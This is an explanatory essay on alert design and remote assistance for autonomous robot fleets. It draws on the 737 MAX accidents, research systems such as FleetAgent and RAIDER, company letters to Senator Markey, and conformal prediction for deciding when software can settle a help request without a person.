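In each of the two 737 MAX accidents, a single bad sensor reading set off several alerts, none of which led the pilots directly to the right procedure. Lion Air Flight 610 crashed in October 2018, killing 189 people, and Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 crashed in March 2019, killing 157. The US National Transportation Safety Board examined the alerts in *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process*, published in September 2019.

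On both aircraft, the left of the two sensors that measure the angle of the oncoming air read far too high. The false reading activated the captain's *stick shaker*, which vibrates the control column to warn of a stall. It also made the captain's airspeed and altitude disagree with the first officer's, and each disagreement raised an alert. Once the wing flaps were in, the same reading triggered MCAS, a flight control function designed to lower the nose when it is too high. MCAS pushed the nose down for about 10 seconds, then pushed again five seconds after the pilots corrected it. On the Lion Air flight, MCAS pushed the nose down more than 20 times in six minutes.

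The runaway stabiliser procedure would have stopped it by turning off the electric motor that was moving the tail. A different crew had met the same fault in the same Lion Air aircraft on its previous flight. They turned the motor off, turned it back on, saw the problem return and turned it off again. They also worked through the checklists for unreliable airspeed and disagreeing altitudes, and landed safely.

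When Boeing tested how pilots would respond if MCAS activated wrongly, it simulated the stabiliser's movement but not the stick shaker or the disagreement alerts. It assumed, as FAA guidance allowed, that pilots would recognise the fault and act promptly. The NTSB concluded that Boeing had not adequately accounted for the effect of several alerts at once. It saw a similarity with Air France Flight 447, which crashed in 2009 after ice blocked its airspeed probes. French investigators found that the crew could not quickly diagnose the blockage from the successive failure messages.

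Confusing alerts were only part of the cause, since MCAS kept pushing the nose down regardless of what the pilots thought was wrong. But the NTSB considered them important enough to make seven recommendations to the FAA. It said manufacturers should assess all the alerts that a fault can trigger together, and the FAA should develop ways to check assumptions about how pilots respond. It also said the FAA should require tools that help crews find the most urgent action when many alerts are active.

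Congress turned part of this into law. Under *Title 49* of the U.S. Code, the FAA may no longer approve a new airliner design unless its alerting system distinguishes the three classes and helps the crew prioritise what to do. The law exempts designs submitted before 27 December 2020. AIN's *Appropriations Deal Eases Boeing's Max Cert Burden* (2022) reported that Congress thereby spared Boeing from upgrading the alerting system on the MAX 7 and MAX 10, and required narrower changes instead.

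Boeing's *Key 737 MAX upgrade to ease pilot workload* (2026) describes those changes. Five software monitors check whether each sensor behaves as it should, for example whether it swings up briefly at liftoff. If it doesn't, the software blocks or replaces its data before other systems use them, and the pilots see "AOA FAIL" with the side that failed. Boeing's engineers searched several million flight records and concluded that the monitors would have caught every past failure of these sensors. Boeing also added a switch that lets pilots turn off the stick shaker, in case a new kind of failure gets past the monitors.

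It also resolves a conflict in the older guidance. According to DOT (2013), the tone of a time-critical warning should repeat, with no way to cancel it, until the danger is over, unless it interferes with the crew's response. That is sensible for a real warning, but during a false one the pilots have to diagnose the fault while the control column shakes loudly in their hands.

The FAA certified the MAX 7 on 3 August 2026, after requiring changes to its alerting system (FAA, 2026), and the MAX 10 on 20 October (Ryan, 2026, *FAA Certifies Boeing 737 MAX 10*). The MAX 10's certification triggered two deadlines set out in the FAA's *Implementation of Required Safety Enhancements on Boeing 737 MAX Airplanes* (2025). Newly built MAX aircraft must have the sensor system and the switch, or equivalents, from October 2027, and every MAX in service must have them from October 2029.

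### What changes with a fleet

Pilots who receive an alert already know where their aircraft is and what it was just doing, but a remote operator may not have looked at the robot for hours, or ever. Any limit on response time therefore has to include time to understand the scene. Robot companies could easily repeat Boeing's mistake by timing operators on one clean alert and then giving them a live queue. Once the FAA has issued the regulations, the same US law will require airliner makers to base their assumptions about pilots' response times on tests or other validated methods, which robot companies could already do for their operators.

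An alarm threshold that suits a single vehicle can also be far too sensitive for a fleet, because false alarms add up across the robots. If every machine gives a false warning once in 1,000 operating hours, a pilot who flies 80 hours a month would hear one about once a year. An operator with 43 running robots would hear one every 23 hours, or about every third shift. To match the pilot's rate of about one a year, each robot could give only one false warning in roughly 80,000 hours. The FAA warns that frequent false alerts can lead crews to ignore a real one, and hospitals have had the same trouble with patient alarms.

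The fixed order of wind shear, terrain and traffic doesn't transfer well to robot fleets. It can rank different dangers to one aircraft, but two robots may send the same warning at once, and a list of alert types can't rank one above the other. Ranking them takes an estimate of how long each has left, or another numerical rule for ordering a queue. The circular also allows the most recent alert to go at the top of its class. This may work for the handful of messages in a normal cockpit, but in a fleet that keeps producing requests, the robots that had waited longest would end up at the bottom.

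Robot alarms also need a different rule for interrupting operators. A pilot who drops one procedure for a more urgent one is still looking after the same aircraft, but an operator who switches robots may leave the first one halfway across a junction. An urgent request should go to a free operator if there is one. If not, the software could interrupt someone who is helping a safely parked robot.

Inhibiting minor alerts still makes sense for robot fleets, but for a different reason. During take-off, the aircraft is vulnerable and its crew is busy, and both conditions end together. In a fleet, an operator may be busy with one robot while an unrelated robot gets into trouble. The system can hold back a low-battery message for five minutes, but it should not hold back an alert about anything that could hurt someone.

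Grouping alerts could be more useful for fleets than for aircraft. If traffic lights fail across a district and 30 cars stop, the operator should see one message with a count rather than 30 requests. The group would need the alert class of its most urgent request, and a car stopped on tram tracks should appear separately.

The largest difference is that a manufacturer can list an aircraft's faults and write a checklist for most of them, while a robot on a street meets situations nobody has listed. Checklists would still work for recurring events such as a collision or smoke in the cabin, but the operator has to judge the scene in other cases, partly because bystanders may be affected. Cockpit alerts are classed by what the crew must do for their own aircraft, but a stopped robot may block an ambulance without being in any danger itself.

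### A sample alarm hierarchy for robots

The hierarchy below uses the cockpit definition of urgency and also accounts for people outside the robot. The times are illustrative, and a company would have to set its own from tests with its operators.

| Class | Operator's response | Examples | Presentation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time-critical warning | Notice and act within seconds | Person under the vehicle; vehicle on a level crossing with a train due | Red, spoken message naming the danger, live video opens automatically |
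| Warning | Notice and act immediately | Smoke in the cabin; robot blocking an ambulance | Red, warning tone |
| Caution | Notice immediately, act within minutes | Car stopped in a quiet traffic lane; situation the software cannot identify | Amber, softer tone |
| Advisory | Read at the next look through the list | Parked car that needs a route; low battery | Blue, silent |
| No alert | None | Question that the car has since answered itself | Log entry only |

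If nobody opens a time-critical warning within 10 seconds, the software sends it to a second operator and a supervisor as well.

A request can change class while it waits, just as the FAA lets designers raise an alert's urgency in some phases of flight. In the earlier example of the taxi on tram tracks, the operator has 7 minutes to start helping, so the request begins as a caution. It could become a warning when 2 minutes remain, or immediately if the software doesn't know when the tram is due. Within each class, the time left or the consequences of delay would determine the order.

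Software should be slower to lower an alarm's class than to raise it. On Qantas 32, the fire warning vanished within two seconds, and nearly all the others reset and came back. A robot's warning could also come and go if the robot detects a person only intermittently, so the warning should stay until an operator has looked or the trigger has been absent for a set time.

Treating unidentified situations as cautions is the most debatable choice here. If they make up a large share of requests, operators will soon learn very little from an amber alert. A company could make them advisories when nobody is nearby, but checking for people relies on the same sensors that failed to identify the situation.

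The classes also cover only alerts that a robot can raise. The FAA wants cockpit designers to check whether one failure could disable both a system and the alert that should report it. A robot whose main computer has crashed can't report the crash, so separate fleet software should raise a warning when a robot's regular messages stop.

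## How does software describe a robot's problem and propose a solution?

An operator who opens a help request has a few seconds to understand a scene that the robot may have been in for minutes. If a robotaxi has stopped behind a lorry on a narrow street, the operator needs to know what the car has detected, what it was doing before it stopped, and why it stopped. The reason matters because "the lorry is in the way" and "the software can't determine whether the lorry is parked" call for different help. The operator also needs to know what the car plans to do if nobody answers and what has changed since it sent the request, such as whether the lorry has left.

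Safe remote assistance depends partly on the operator quickly understanding the situation, according to MITRE (2025), a non-profit research organisation. Showing the operator everything doesn't achieve this, so designers have to choose what to show. In *A User-Centered Teleoperation GUI for Automated Vehicles*, Wolf, Schmidt and colleagues (2025) set out to identify which information operators need for remote driving and for remote assistance. In *Introducing ROADS*, Colley, Westhauser and colleagues (2025) describe complaints of both too little and too much information in earlier trials. People who monitored ten automated trucks complained that they lacked a full view around the vehicle and couldn't tell when it would be able to drive itself again. In a public transport control centre with six monitors, some of the feedback was that there was too much information.

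### Four ways to present the same stop

| Format | Example | Main advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw video | Live view of the lorry and the street | Can show things the car failed to detect | Slow to interpret, and leaves out the car's reasons |
| Structured question | "Is the lorry parked?" | Quick to answer | Useless if it is the wrong question |
| Written summary | "Stopped for 40 seconds behind a lorry with its hazard lights on; oncoming lane clear" | Gives the history and the cause | Hides whatever it leaves out |
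| Proposed plan | "Pass the lorry using the oncoming lane. Approve?" | Least work when the plan is right | Easy to approve without checking |

Video is the only one of the four that gives the operator evidence the car's software hasn't already interpreted. But Zhang, Gurumadaiah and colleagues point out that compressed camera streams sent over 5G often lack the depth and spatial cues an operator needs in a complex scene. Video also can't show what the car plans to do. According to Zoox's reply to Senator Markey, its tool shows operators the car's planned actions along with what the car sees and hears.

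The formats work best together. The operator can use a summary to find the right part of the video, then watch that part to check the summary.

### FleetAgent

*FleetAgent*, a research system from Purdue University and Toyota, produces a written description and an urgency score together. It runs on a cloud server and uses a *multimodal language model*, which accepts other kinds of data as well as text.

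The car sends its planned path and the position, heading and predicted path of each object it has detected. It also sends map features such as lane dividers and crosswalks, drawn as lines. The message contains no video and takes up about 40 kilobytes, whereas the raw camera images take up about 25 megabytes.

Written out as text, such a message often exceeds 10,000 tokens, the word fragments that a language model processes. That takes a lot of memory, so the researchers built a component called VecFormer to shorten it:

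1. VecFormer converts each line or path into a single *embedding*, a list of numbers that the language model can take in like a word.
2. It scores each map feature and object for relevance to the car's planned path, using the same kind of attention calculation that language models use internally.
3. It passes a fixed number of the most relevant items to the language model, Qwen2.5-VL.
4. The model writes a narration of the scene, an explanation of what the car is doing and an evaluation of its plan. It also gives an urgency score from 0 to 10, where 0 means safe and efficient, 5 means safe but inefficient, and 10 means an immediate safety problem.

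Going by the paper's memory figures, the saving would let one 40-gigabyte graphics processor hold the model and messages from about 18 vehicles at once, compared with messages from one vehicle if they were plain text.

Training needed examples of bad plans, which recordings of ordinary driving rarely contain. The researchers took nuScenes, a public driving dataset, and sorted its human-driven paths into 15 types, such as turning while slowing down. In some scenes, they then replaced the driver's real path with one of another type. For example, a car that had kept a steady speed might now accelerate into the vehicle ahead. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash drafted the descriptions and urgency scores, and human annotators corrected them. The resulting dataset, VecEval, has 12,754 training samples and 1,982 test samples.

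Training had three stages. VecFormer first learned to fill in missing points on lines and paths. The researchers then aligned its embeddings with the language model by having the model describe them in response to short, fixed prompts. Only the last stage used the human-checked descriptions and scores.

In the main test, an urgency score is wrong if it is below the human label or more than 2 points above it. FleetAgent was wrong on 12.12% of the test samples, about 240 of them. General-purpose models were wrong on 13.6% to 16.1%, depending on the model and whether it received images or text.

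This is weaker evidence than it looks. About 85% of the test samples show ordinary human driving, most of which presumably deserves a score near 0. A program that ignored the data and gave every car a 2 would count as right on every sample labelled 0, 1 or 2. If those are the human-driven samples, the program would be wrong on only about 15%, roughly as often as the general-purpose models. The paper doesn't make this comparison. It also doesn't separate urgent cases that scored too low from harmless ones that scored too high, and an operator would care much more about the first kind.

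FleetAgent's descriptions did less well. An automatic judge accepted 56% of them and 79% of Gemini's, but the comparison is unfair to FleetAgent because Gemini had drafted the reference answers.

No operators took part, so it is still unknown whether the descriptions help anyone understand a scene faster. The researchers tested everything on recorded data because they had no access to a live remote assistance system, and they list studies with people as future work. The altered plans also only partly represent real help requests, which often come from a car that has stopped and has no workable plan.

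FleetAgent is also limited by its design, because it receives only what the car's own software detected. If the car failed to detect a person lying behind it, the message will omit that person and FleetAgent will describe an empty road.

### How often do language models explain a failure correctly?

Research on household robots and robot arms gives clearer error rates, because the researchers usually know the true cause of a failure and can check the software's explanation against it.

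*RAIDER* (Izquierdo-Badiola, Rizzo and Alenyà, 2025) gives the language model GPT-4o tools for inspecting a simulated household. The model first matches the words of an instruction to objects in the scene. It then generates questions about what could prevent the action, such as whether something is blocking an apple, and calls tools to answer them before it describes the problem. Its explanations were correct 88.8% of the time and took about 4.5 seconds on average. When the same model got a full description of the scene instead of the tools, it was correct 76.2% of the time.

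Extra detail also made recovery plans worse. A second model wrote plans for problems that RAIDER had detected correctly. It produced a valid plan in 85.1% of cases when given the explanation alone, but in only 69.0% when also given a scene description. People might not be distracted in the same way, but the result is some reason to put the cause first in a summary and let the video show the rest of the scene. The tools got their answers from the simulator's records, so a robot relying on real cameras would probably do worse.

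*Model Reconciliation through Explainability and Collaborative Recovery in Assistive Robotics* (Besch, Mai and colleagues, 2026) describes a system for a robot arm mounted on a wheelchair. When a user asks why the robot can't do something, a language model searches the robot's internal records for the mismatch, such as a cup the robot has no record of or a microwave its records show as closed. In tests on 40 recorded or staged situations, each run three times, the system was right every time about missing objects, 78.8% of the time about unmet conditions, and 78.1% of the time when suggesting how to recover.

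Some errors occurred because the robot's database listed a kitchen cabinet under its IKEA product name, and the model sometimes misidentified it as an IKEA bag. Adding a small dictionary of such names raised accuracy on unmet conditions to 92.4%. A model given only the camera image and general background did considerably worse on every test, which suggests that a fleet's summariser needs the robot's internal records as well as its camera images. Besch and colleagues didn't test whether users found the explanations helpful.

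In these two studies, the model started with either a specific action to check or a person's question. Judging from a recording whether a task succeeded seems to be harder. *FailBench* (Navasardyan, Danielyan and Davtyan, 2026) tested 13 models on 2,197 attempts by robots to handle objects, drawn from 14 public sources. The best model, Gemini 3 Flash, reached a *balanced accuracy* of 0.77. This measure is the average of the share of successes and the share of failures that a model identifies correctly, so guessing gives 0.5. Models did well when success depended on which object had moved, but none exceeded 0.60 on assembly tasks where success depended on contact, such as fitting a peg fully into its hole.

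Training a model specifically for this task hasn't solved the problem yet. Pacaud, Garcia and colleagues (2025) argued in *Guardian* that such models generalise poorly because recordings of failures are scarce, so they generated a large set by altering successful attempts. The resulting model improved a robot's success rate in their own tests, but on FailBench, which covers a wider range of sources, it scored 0.63, below most of the general-purpose models.

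Other results are harder to interpret. *Unsupervised Discovery of Failure Taxonomies from Deployment Logs* (2025) reports a similarity of 0.60 between a model's explanations and experts', and a score of 0.76 from a language model acting as judge. Neither score is an error rate, and an explanation can match the expert's in nearly every respect but still blame the wrong object. *LLM4Log* (2026), a review of research on summarising computer logs, likewise finds that scores based on shared wording only partly reflect how useful a summary is during an incident.

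### Omission, invention and stale data

Missed checks may be the most common cause of wrong explanations. They caused 47.4% of RAIDER's wrong explanations, for example when the model never checked whether another object was in the way. In another 26.3%, the model collected everything it needed but drew the wrong conclusion.

Omissions can also happen before the model writes anything. *LLM4Log* finds that the quality of a summary depends heavily on which log entries the model receives. FleetAgent also filters its input, keeping only the items most relevant to the planned path. A child standing beside the car but away from that path could rank low and be left out, and the operator could not tell that the child had been in the message. One remedy is a summary with fixed fields, which would show a missing check as "people behind the car: not checked".

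RAIDER's software warns when the model gives a final answer before its tool calls have returned results, since the model may have made the results up. It also warns when the model calls a tool that doesn't exist. These checks don't catch cases where the model misinterprets a real reading, as with the IKEA bag.

An explanation can also accurately reflect the robot's records when the records are wrong. In one of Besch and colleagues' examples, the robot can't open a drawer because it has recorded the drawer as already open. A user who reads the explanation and can see the drawer can correct the record. A remote operator needs a camera view of the drawer to do the same, which is a strong reason to keep the video next to the text.

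In FailBench, models leaned towards reporting success when the evidence was ambiguous, and giving them more reasoning effort didn't remove the bias. A summariser with the same bias would tend to reassure operators even when it had little evidence.

A summary can also go out of date. FleetAgent takes 4.4 seconds on average to reply, during which a pedestrian can walk about 6 metres. The wait in the queue is usually a bigger problem. If the software writes the summary when a request arrives and the request then waits two minutes, "oncoming lane clear" describes the road as it was two minutes ago.

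Companies have some protection against this. According to Zoox's letter to the senator, a car would not act on guidance based on stale video or audio if that guidance was unsafe or conflicted with reality. May Mobility's system blocks expired commands. Both safeguards apply to the vehicle's movements, so they don't help an operator who reads an old summary and decides that the request can wait. To help that operator, the software would need to rewrite the summary when the operator opens it and show the time of each observation.

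### Plans to approve or replace

Operators at Motional and May Mobility can approve a plan the vehicle proposes or suggest something else. In an example from Motional's reply to Senator Markey, a car has stopped at unusual traffic controls in a pick-up area. The operator might suggest two consecutive lane changes to get past a blockage instead of waiting for it to clear.

At May Mobility, the choices that operators approve can take the vehicle outside its pre-approved driving behaviour, so an approval carries more weight than the word "assistance" implies. French law explicitly treats acknowledging a manoeuvre proposed by the system as a remote intervention, which only an authorised person with the right driving licence may carry out, according to the French transport directorate (DGITM, 2024).

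Proposed plans can save time even if they are often wrong. Suppose an operator needs 10 seconds to check a plan and 40 seconds to devise one. If 80% of the proposed plans are right and the operator catches all the wrong ones, the average request takes 10 + (0.2 × 40) = 18 seconds. With these times, the proposals save time as long as more than a quarter of them are right. But if the operator overlooks one wrong plan in ten, 2% of all requests end with a wrong plan. If the operator approves every plan unchecked, that rises to 20%.

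Neither company told the senator how often its operators reject a plan, so outsiders can't do this calculation with real numbers. Motional also wrote that plans reviewed by its operators can become training data for its driving software. This should reduce requests over time if the reviews are careful, but if operators approve bad plans, the software will learn to repeat its mistakes.

### Proposals drawn from past sessions

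Sending the operator ready-made options goes back to at least 2018. *Autonomous Vehicle Control System Implementing Teleassistance* (Kroop, Sedgewick and Way, 2018), a patent application from Uber, describes a vehicle that recognises when it needs remote help and works out several possible decisions.

GM Cruise's *Streamlined Proposal for Remote Assistance System of an Autonomous Vehicle*, an application dated 30 January 2025, instead takes the options from the fleet's earlier assistance sessions. When a request arrives, the software identifies its context, which can include features of the scene, characteristics of the vehicle and the task involved. It then measures how similar this context is to those of earlier sessions and uses the similarity to choose one or more proposals.

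Reusing an earlier operator's answer should work well for roadworks that dozens of cars pass in a day, because later operators could start from the first one's solution. It's riskier when two scenes match on everything the software compares but differ in some other way. For example, the same van may be blocking the same lane as yesterday, but today a police officer is directing traffic around it. The software might also propose one wrong answer for every later car at that site. Showing the operator when the earlier session took place and how it ended would help, as would removing sessions in which the car rejected the advice.

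### Yes-or-no questions and open ones

A yes-or-no question is quick to answer and gives the car a reply it can use directly, but it limits the operator to possibilities the car's software has already identified. An operator who is asked whether a lorry is parked can't reply that the street ahead is flooded. Operators can also answer a simple question incorrectly, as happened with a Waymo car's question about a school bus in Austin.

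Open answers let an operator give solutions that the car would not have proposed. Waymo gives the example of a car on a narrow, blocked street. Its cars don't normally drive across private driveways, but an operator's guidance let this one use the extra space to make way for a truck. *Designing Remote Assistance Interfaces for Automated Vehicles*, a poster from the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology, says more generally that an operator who draws the path has more freedom and can fit it to the situation.

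Specifying a path by hand takes effort. Colley and colleagues had 23 people guide simulated cars through motorway roadworks. One to four cars requested help at the same time, and participants had 120 seconds to deal with all of them. Participants either chose among paths the system offered, placed a series of points for the car to follow, or drew the path with the mouse. They preferred choosing among offered paths and rated it the most usable, although it scored lower on satisfaction. They resolved the fewest requests when drawing.

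Part of the difference comes from the set-up. Without zooming out, a participant needed at least three inputs per car when choosing paths, seven when placing points and ten when drawing. The participants also had no background in the industry, and the simulation had no network delay. Most importantly for triage, the experiment tested only one kind of scene, so it can't show how people would do when none of the offered paths was any good.

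A sensible compromise is to offer a few specific answers along with "none of these", which opens the drawing tool, and "can't tell", which keeps the car where it is or passes the request to a more senior operator. Both buttons would slow some requests down, so a company that measures its operators mainly on speed would discourage them from using either.

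## Which help requests can software settle without a person?

An operator still needs several seconds to check a proposed plan. First-line resolution removes that check, because the software answers the request itself or finds that the robot no longer needs an answer. However, a request that the software closes wrongly becomes a silent failure, because nobody is in a position to notice the mistake.

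### Five ways to settle a request

The simplest way for software to settle a request is to wait and check again. Suppose a car requests help to determine whether the lorry ahead is parked, and half a minute later the lorry drives off. The car then has unusually good evidence that the problem is solved, because it can detect the lane emptying and then drive along it. The evidence is much weaker if the obstacle has only dropped out of the sensors' view. A person who was standing in front of the car and is now lying under it would also seem to have gone, so the software should close the request only after detecting the obstacle leaving.

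Scripted recovery runs a fixed series of commands for a known fault. Tesla's reply to Senator Markey lists system reboots and short nudges forwards or backwards among the commands its operators can send, and software could send the same commands without a person. A reboot can clear an error message without fixing the fault that caused it, so better evidence of a fix is that the robot finishes what it was doing and the fault doesn't return for a set time. A script also needs a limit on attempts, or a robot could keep rebooting without anyone finding out.

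A robot that replans looks for another route or another way to do the task. If it arrives, the new route was passable, but it may not have been legal or considerate. A car that illegally passes a stopped school bus also arrives. The planner that chose the route can't reliably check for this, so the check has to come from something else, such as a separate set of traffic rules.

Software can also apply a past answer directly, whereas GM Cruise's patent application used earlier sessions to suggest options to an operator. Map updates do something similar for a whole fleet. *Baemin delivery robots complete 99.2% of journeys without human help* (Lee, 2026) describes how the Korean company Woowa Brothers updates its delivery robots' maps with data the robots collect on their daily rounds, including data on construction work. If one robot finds a pavement closed, the next may not need to request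 help there. Reusing an answer is justified if it worked before and the scene is still the same. Because scenes change, each answer needs an expiry time, and the software should withdraw it for every robot after one failure.

Finally, the robot can send its question to a larger model on a server. The evidence is weakest here, because the model's answer is often all there is to go on. Watching for another minute will probably show whether a lorry is parked, but if the model said the car may cross a junction, a safe crossing proves very little about whether that answer was right. Asking the model to confirm its own success isn't much help either, because the models in the FailBench tests tended to report success when the evidence was ambiguous.

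### What the companies report

Waymo says its cars resolve a "vast majority" of their requests before an operator answers, which is the broadest such claim from any large fleet. It's plausible, since many obstacles on a street move within seconds, but it's hard to estimate from it how much operator time is saved.

A request that a car resolves before an operator answers can still take up the operator's time. If a car withdraws its question after 8 seconds, an operator may already have spent 6 of them studying the video. The resolution rate also depends on the mix of requests. Waymo's cars sometimes ask for help when they could confidently proceed, and they can easily resolve those requests on their own. A company could therefore raise its resolution rate just by having its cars ask more often.

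The number of requests per mile that people answer would be more useful. Waymo says in its letter that better driving software has materially reduced requests per mile, but the company withheld the rate as a trade secret.

Static obstacles fell from about 90% of Motional's remote interactions to about 6%, but these shares don't show whether the total number of interactions rose or fell. Suppose there were 1,000 interactions over some distance in 2022, 900 of them about obstacles. If the other 100 stayed constant, a 6% share means that about 6 obstacle cases remain and the total fell by 89%. If the other kinds grew to 1,000, perhaps because the cars now drive in harder places, about 64 obstacle cases remain and the total rose slightly.

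They also mostly describe something other than first-line resolution. Motional credits better lane changes and avoidance, which means its cars no longer needed to request help. That is even better for operators than having software answer the requests. But the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey notes that Motional's vehicles typically operate with a person supervising on board, so its remote interactions may not show what a fully driverless fleet would need.

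Woowa Brothers runs delivery robots in Seoul for its food delivery service, Baemin. Lee, drawing on a company announcement of 2 December 2026 rather than a study, reports that the robots cover 99.2% of their distance without human intervention and that remote interventions per delivery have fallen to about an eighth of their initial level. One operator can now oversee more than 20 robots, up from two or three when the service began in February 2025. That number had passed 10 by April, according to *배민, 로봇 '딜리' 상용화 2년차…라이더 파트너로 키운다* (변, 2026).

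A share of distance is a poor measure of how often people step in. The robots cover about 7,000 km a month, so 0.8% is about 56 km. That could be 56 interventions of a kilometre each or 5,600 of ten metres. A robot that stands still while an operator answers a question might add nothing to the figure.

The figure of 20 robots per operator may also overstate how many moving robots one person supervises. Twenty robots that work 14 hours a day and together cover 7,000 km a month drive a combined 17 km or so each hour. If a robot moves at a walking pace of 5 km an hour, that is equivalent to only three or four robots moving at once. The others are presumably loading, waiting at crossings or standing idle. The fleet has only a little over 20 robots, so nobody yet knows how many one operator could manage in a larger fleet.

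Woowa Brothers attributes the rise to a change in its monitoring system, which now gives operators a specific task only when a robot needs help. Operators used to watch every robot continuously. That change alone could account for much of the rise, because a person who has to watch every screen can't cover many robots, however rarely the robots fail. Kim Byung-oh, who heads the robotics laboratory, also said the company had gradually moved decisions from people to the system. The announcement doesn't show how much each change contributed.

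None of the three companies reports how often its software closed a request wrongly. Without that number, a high resolution rate could mean either that the software is very capable or that it is too quick to carry on.

### Waymo's patent application

Waymo has also applied for a patent on having a larger model answer its cars' questions. Prosecution Insights' *Methods and Systems for using a Visual Language Model* reproduces the claims as the US patent examiner recited them. (A visual language model takes in images as well as text.) In the main claim:

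1. The car's computer detects an unexpected issue that keeps the car from following its path.
2. It generates a question about the issue.
3. It sends the question to a remote computer, along with the part of the sensor data in which it detected the issue.
4. The model on the remote computer answers the question, and the car's computer uses the answer to decide how to drive.

In other claims, the car sends the larger model a multiple-choice question. If the car can't identify an object with enough confidence, it offers two possible identifications. If something blocks its path, it offers two alternative paths when its confidence in them falls below a threshold. The question can also be about the cabin, such as whether a passenger left something behind. In one claim, the car pulls over or stays where it is, keeps monitoring the problem, and drives on when either the answer arrives or the situation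 changes.

These claims don't involve a person. The model gives a second opinion, but the car can limit the model's options and data. If the model must pick between the car's two guesses about an object and both are wrong, its answer will also be wrong. And if the car sends only the data in which it found the problem, the model may never receive data showing a police officer on the other side waving traffic through. A human operator at Waymo can look around the car and rewind the video.

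Waymo filed the application in December 2023. The examiner rejected all 20 claims in November 2025, Waymo responded in April 2026, and the record showed no grant as of late May. The rejection is weak evidence about whether the idea was new. To show that "VLM" was already known, the examiner cited an earlier patent in which the letters stand for "vehicle lifecycle manager", a component that controls a car's power state.

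The application doesn't show that Waymo uses the model it describes. Waymo's letter to the senator, written more than two years after the filing, mentions no such model and describes only human operators giving advice.

### When is it worth leaving out the person?

The choice between automating a request and escalating it comes down to comparing two costs. Software should settle a request if

(software's error rate − person's error rate) × cost of an error < cost of human handling + cost of waiting

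If an error costs 2,000 and human handling with waiting costs 2, the software's error rate has to be less than 2 ÷ 2,000, or 0.1 percentage points, above the operators' rate. Operators make mistakes too, as the Waymo operator did with the school bus in Austin. If they get 0.5% of such requests wrong, the software is worth using as long as it gets less than 0.6% wrong.

The limit depends on the type of request. If a wrong answer costs 50, because the car only takes a detour, the software can be wrong an extra 4% of the time. If a wrong answer could injure someone and the company puts that at 1,000,000, the limit is two errors in a million, which no company could realistically demonstrate from its own records. Average accuracy over all requests is therefore not enough, because software that is right 99.95% of the time overall could still be wrong about one school bus in twenty.

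The rule permits a higher error rate when operators are busy and waits are longer. Suppose the cost of 2 consists of 1 for the operator's time and 1 for the wait. If a power cut stops dozens of cars and waits become 20 times longer, the total rises to 21 and the permitted extra error rate rises to about 1%. This is right in theory because long waits do real harm, but it loosens the standard tenfold when the software is probably processing scenes that are rare in its past operation, and when error rates from ordinary days no longer apply.

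Waymo told California's utilities regulator in a filing that its cars treat dark traffic lights as four-way stops, but that a car may in some cases ask an operator to confirm that it is safe to proceed. The software already has an answer, and the operator is checking it. This seems sensible when the check takes seconds and only one junction has lost power, but much less so when a whole district has.

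In *Learning When a Robot Should Ask For Help* (2026), a robot exploring on its own learns to compare how things will probably turn out if it continues alone and if a person helps. The prediction for help accounts for the operator's expertise and whether help is likely to improve progress, since a robot stuck in a way nobody can fix remotely should not take up an operator's time. The method also tracks the robot's recent progress, so it can distinguish a robot that is recovering from one that has stalled. For a street robot, though, the measure of progress would have to account for harm to other people, which is much harder to learn from the robot's own experience.

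### Confidence thresholds

The software has to estimate its chance of error on each request, usually by subtracting the probability of the model's best answer from 100%. If operators never erred, a limit of 0.1% would mean that the software could act only on answers with a probability of at least 99.9%.

This works if the probabilities are calibrated, but often they aren't. Feliren, Asyhari and Saputra (2026), in *ENCP*, point out that neural networks can be overconfident and that their uncertainty estimates often get worse in surroundings that differ from the training data. If 2% of the answers with a stated confidence of 99.9% are wrong, accepting an answer at that confidence costs 40 on average, compared with 2 for asking a person.

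### Conformal prediction

*Conformal prediction* avoids relying on the model's probabilities directly. It compares each new case with past cases in which the right answer is known. In its basic form it works like this:

1. Collect past requests that the model wasn't trained on, with their correct answers.
2. For each one, calculate a score of 1 minus the probability that the model gave to the correct answer. A high score means the model found the truth surprising.
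3. Choose an acceptable miss rate and find the matching cutoff. With 999 past requests and a miss rate of 1%, the cutoff is the 990th score from the bottom.
4. For a new request, keep every answer whose score is at or below the cutoff.
5. If one answer remains, act on it. If several remain, ask a person.

If the cutoff is 0.7, every answer with a probability of at least 0.3 stays in the set. If the model gives "parked" a probability of 0.92 and "waiting for the lights" 0.08, only "parked" remains, and the car acts on it. If the probabilities are 0.55 and 0.45, both answers remain, and the car requests help from an operator. As long as new requests arise under the same conditions as the old ones, the set includes the right answer at least 99% of the time, even if the model's probabilities are badly calibrated.

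For the 0.1% limit, the company needs at least 999 past requests. With exactly 999, the cutoff is the highest score among them. With fewer, the method rules out no answers, so the car always asks a person. This is sensible when there is too little data, but it means that rare types of request will go to people for a long time.

The guarantee is also looser than it sounds because it covers all requests together, including those that go to a person. If the software settles half of them, all the misses could fall in that half, making the error rate among settled requests 0.2% instead of 0.1%. The misses could also cluster in one dangerous type of request, just as a good overall average can hide errors about school buses.

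Sometimes the model spreads its probability over so many answers that none passes the cutoff. The system by Feliren and colleagues then chooses the most probable action, but a fleet would do better to ask a person.

Their main concern is that a robot makes many decisions in a row. They studied software that follows written directions through a building, where one wrong turn changes everything it sees afterwards. Calibrating on individual steps missed the target coverage in most settings. They instead scored each past route by its worst step, so that the guarantee covers a whole new route. When the test routes came from the same pool as the calibration routes, average coverage stayed within 0.2 percentage points of the target.

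They also used the number of remaining actions to decide when the agent should ask for help. The helper in their tests was a program that always had the right action available, but real operators don't always know it.

### Unfamiliar cases

All of this depends on new requests resembling old ones, which they may not when a robot fleet enters a new city. When Feliren and colleagues switched their tests from familiar buildings to new ones, average coverage per step still met the target, but coverage of whole routes fell below it.

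A fleet's calibration can also become invalid while the fleet stays in the same area. *Distributed Interactive Conformal Prediction for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) points out that a guarantee can fail after an update to the system's safety margins, because the robots then behave differently and produce different data. Such a shift can be large. A cutoff calibrated on Motional's requests from 2022 would rest mostly on static obstacles, which now make up 6% of its interactions. A company would therefore need to recalibrate after each major software release, but would have few new examples to use in the first weeks.

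One response is to widen the margin. *Conformal Signal Temporal Logic for Robust Reinforcement Learning Control* (2026) describes a method that enlarges the prediction sets enough to keep the guarantee under moderate shifts. The method assumes a limit on how far the new conditions can differ from the old ones. That may be reasonable for a gradual change such as winter light, but it's hard to see how anyone would set the limit for a flooded street or a parade.

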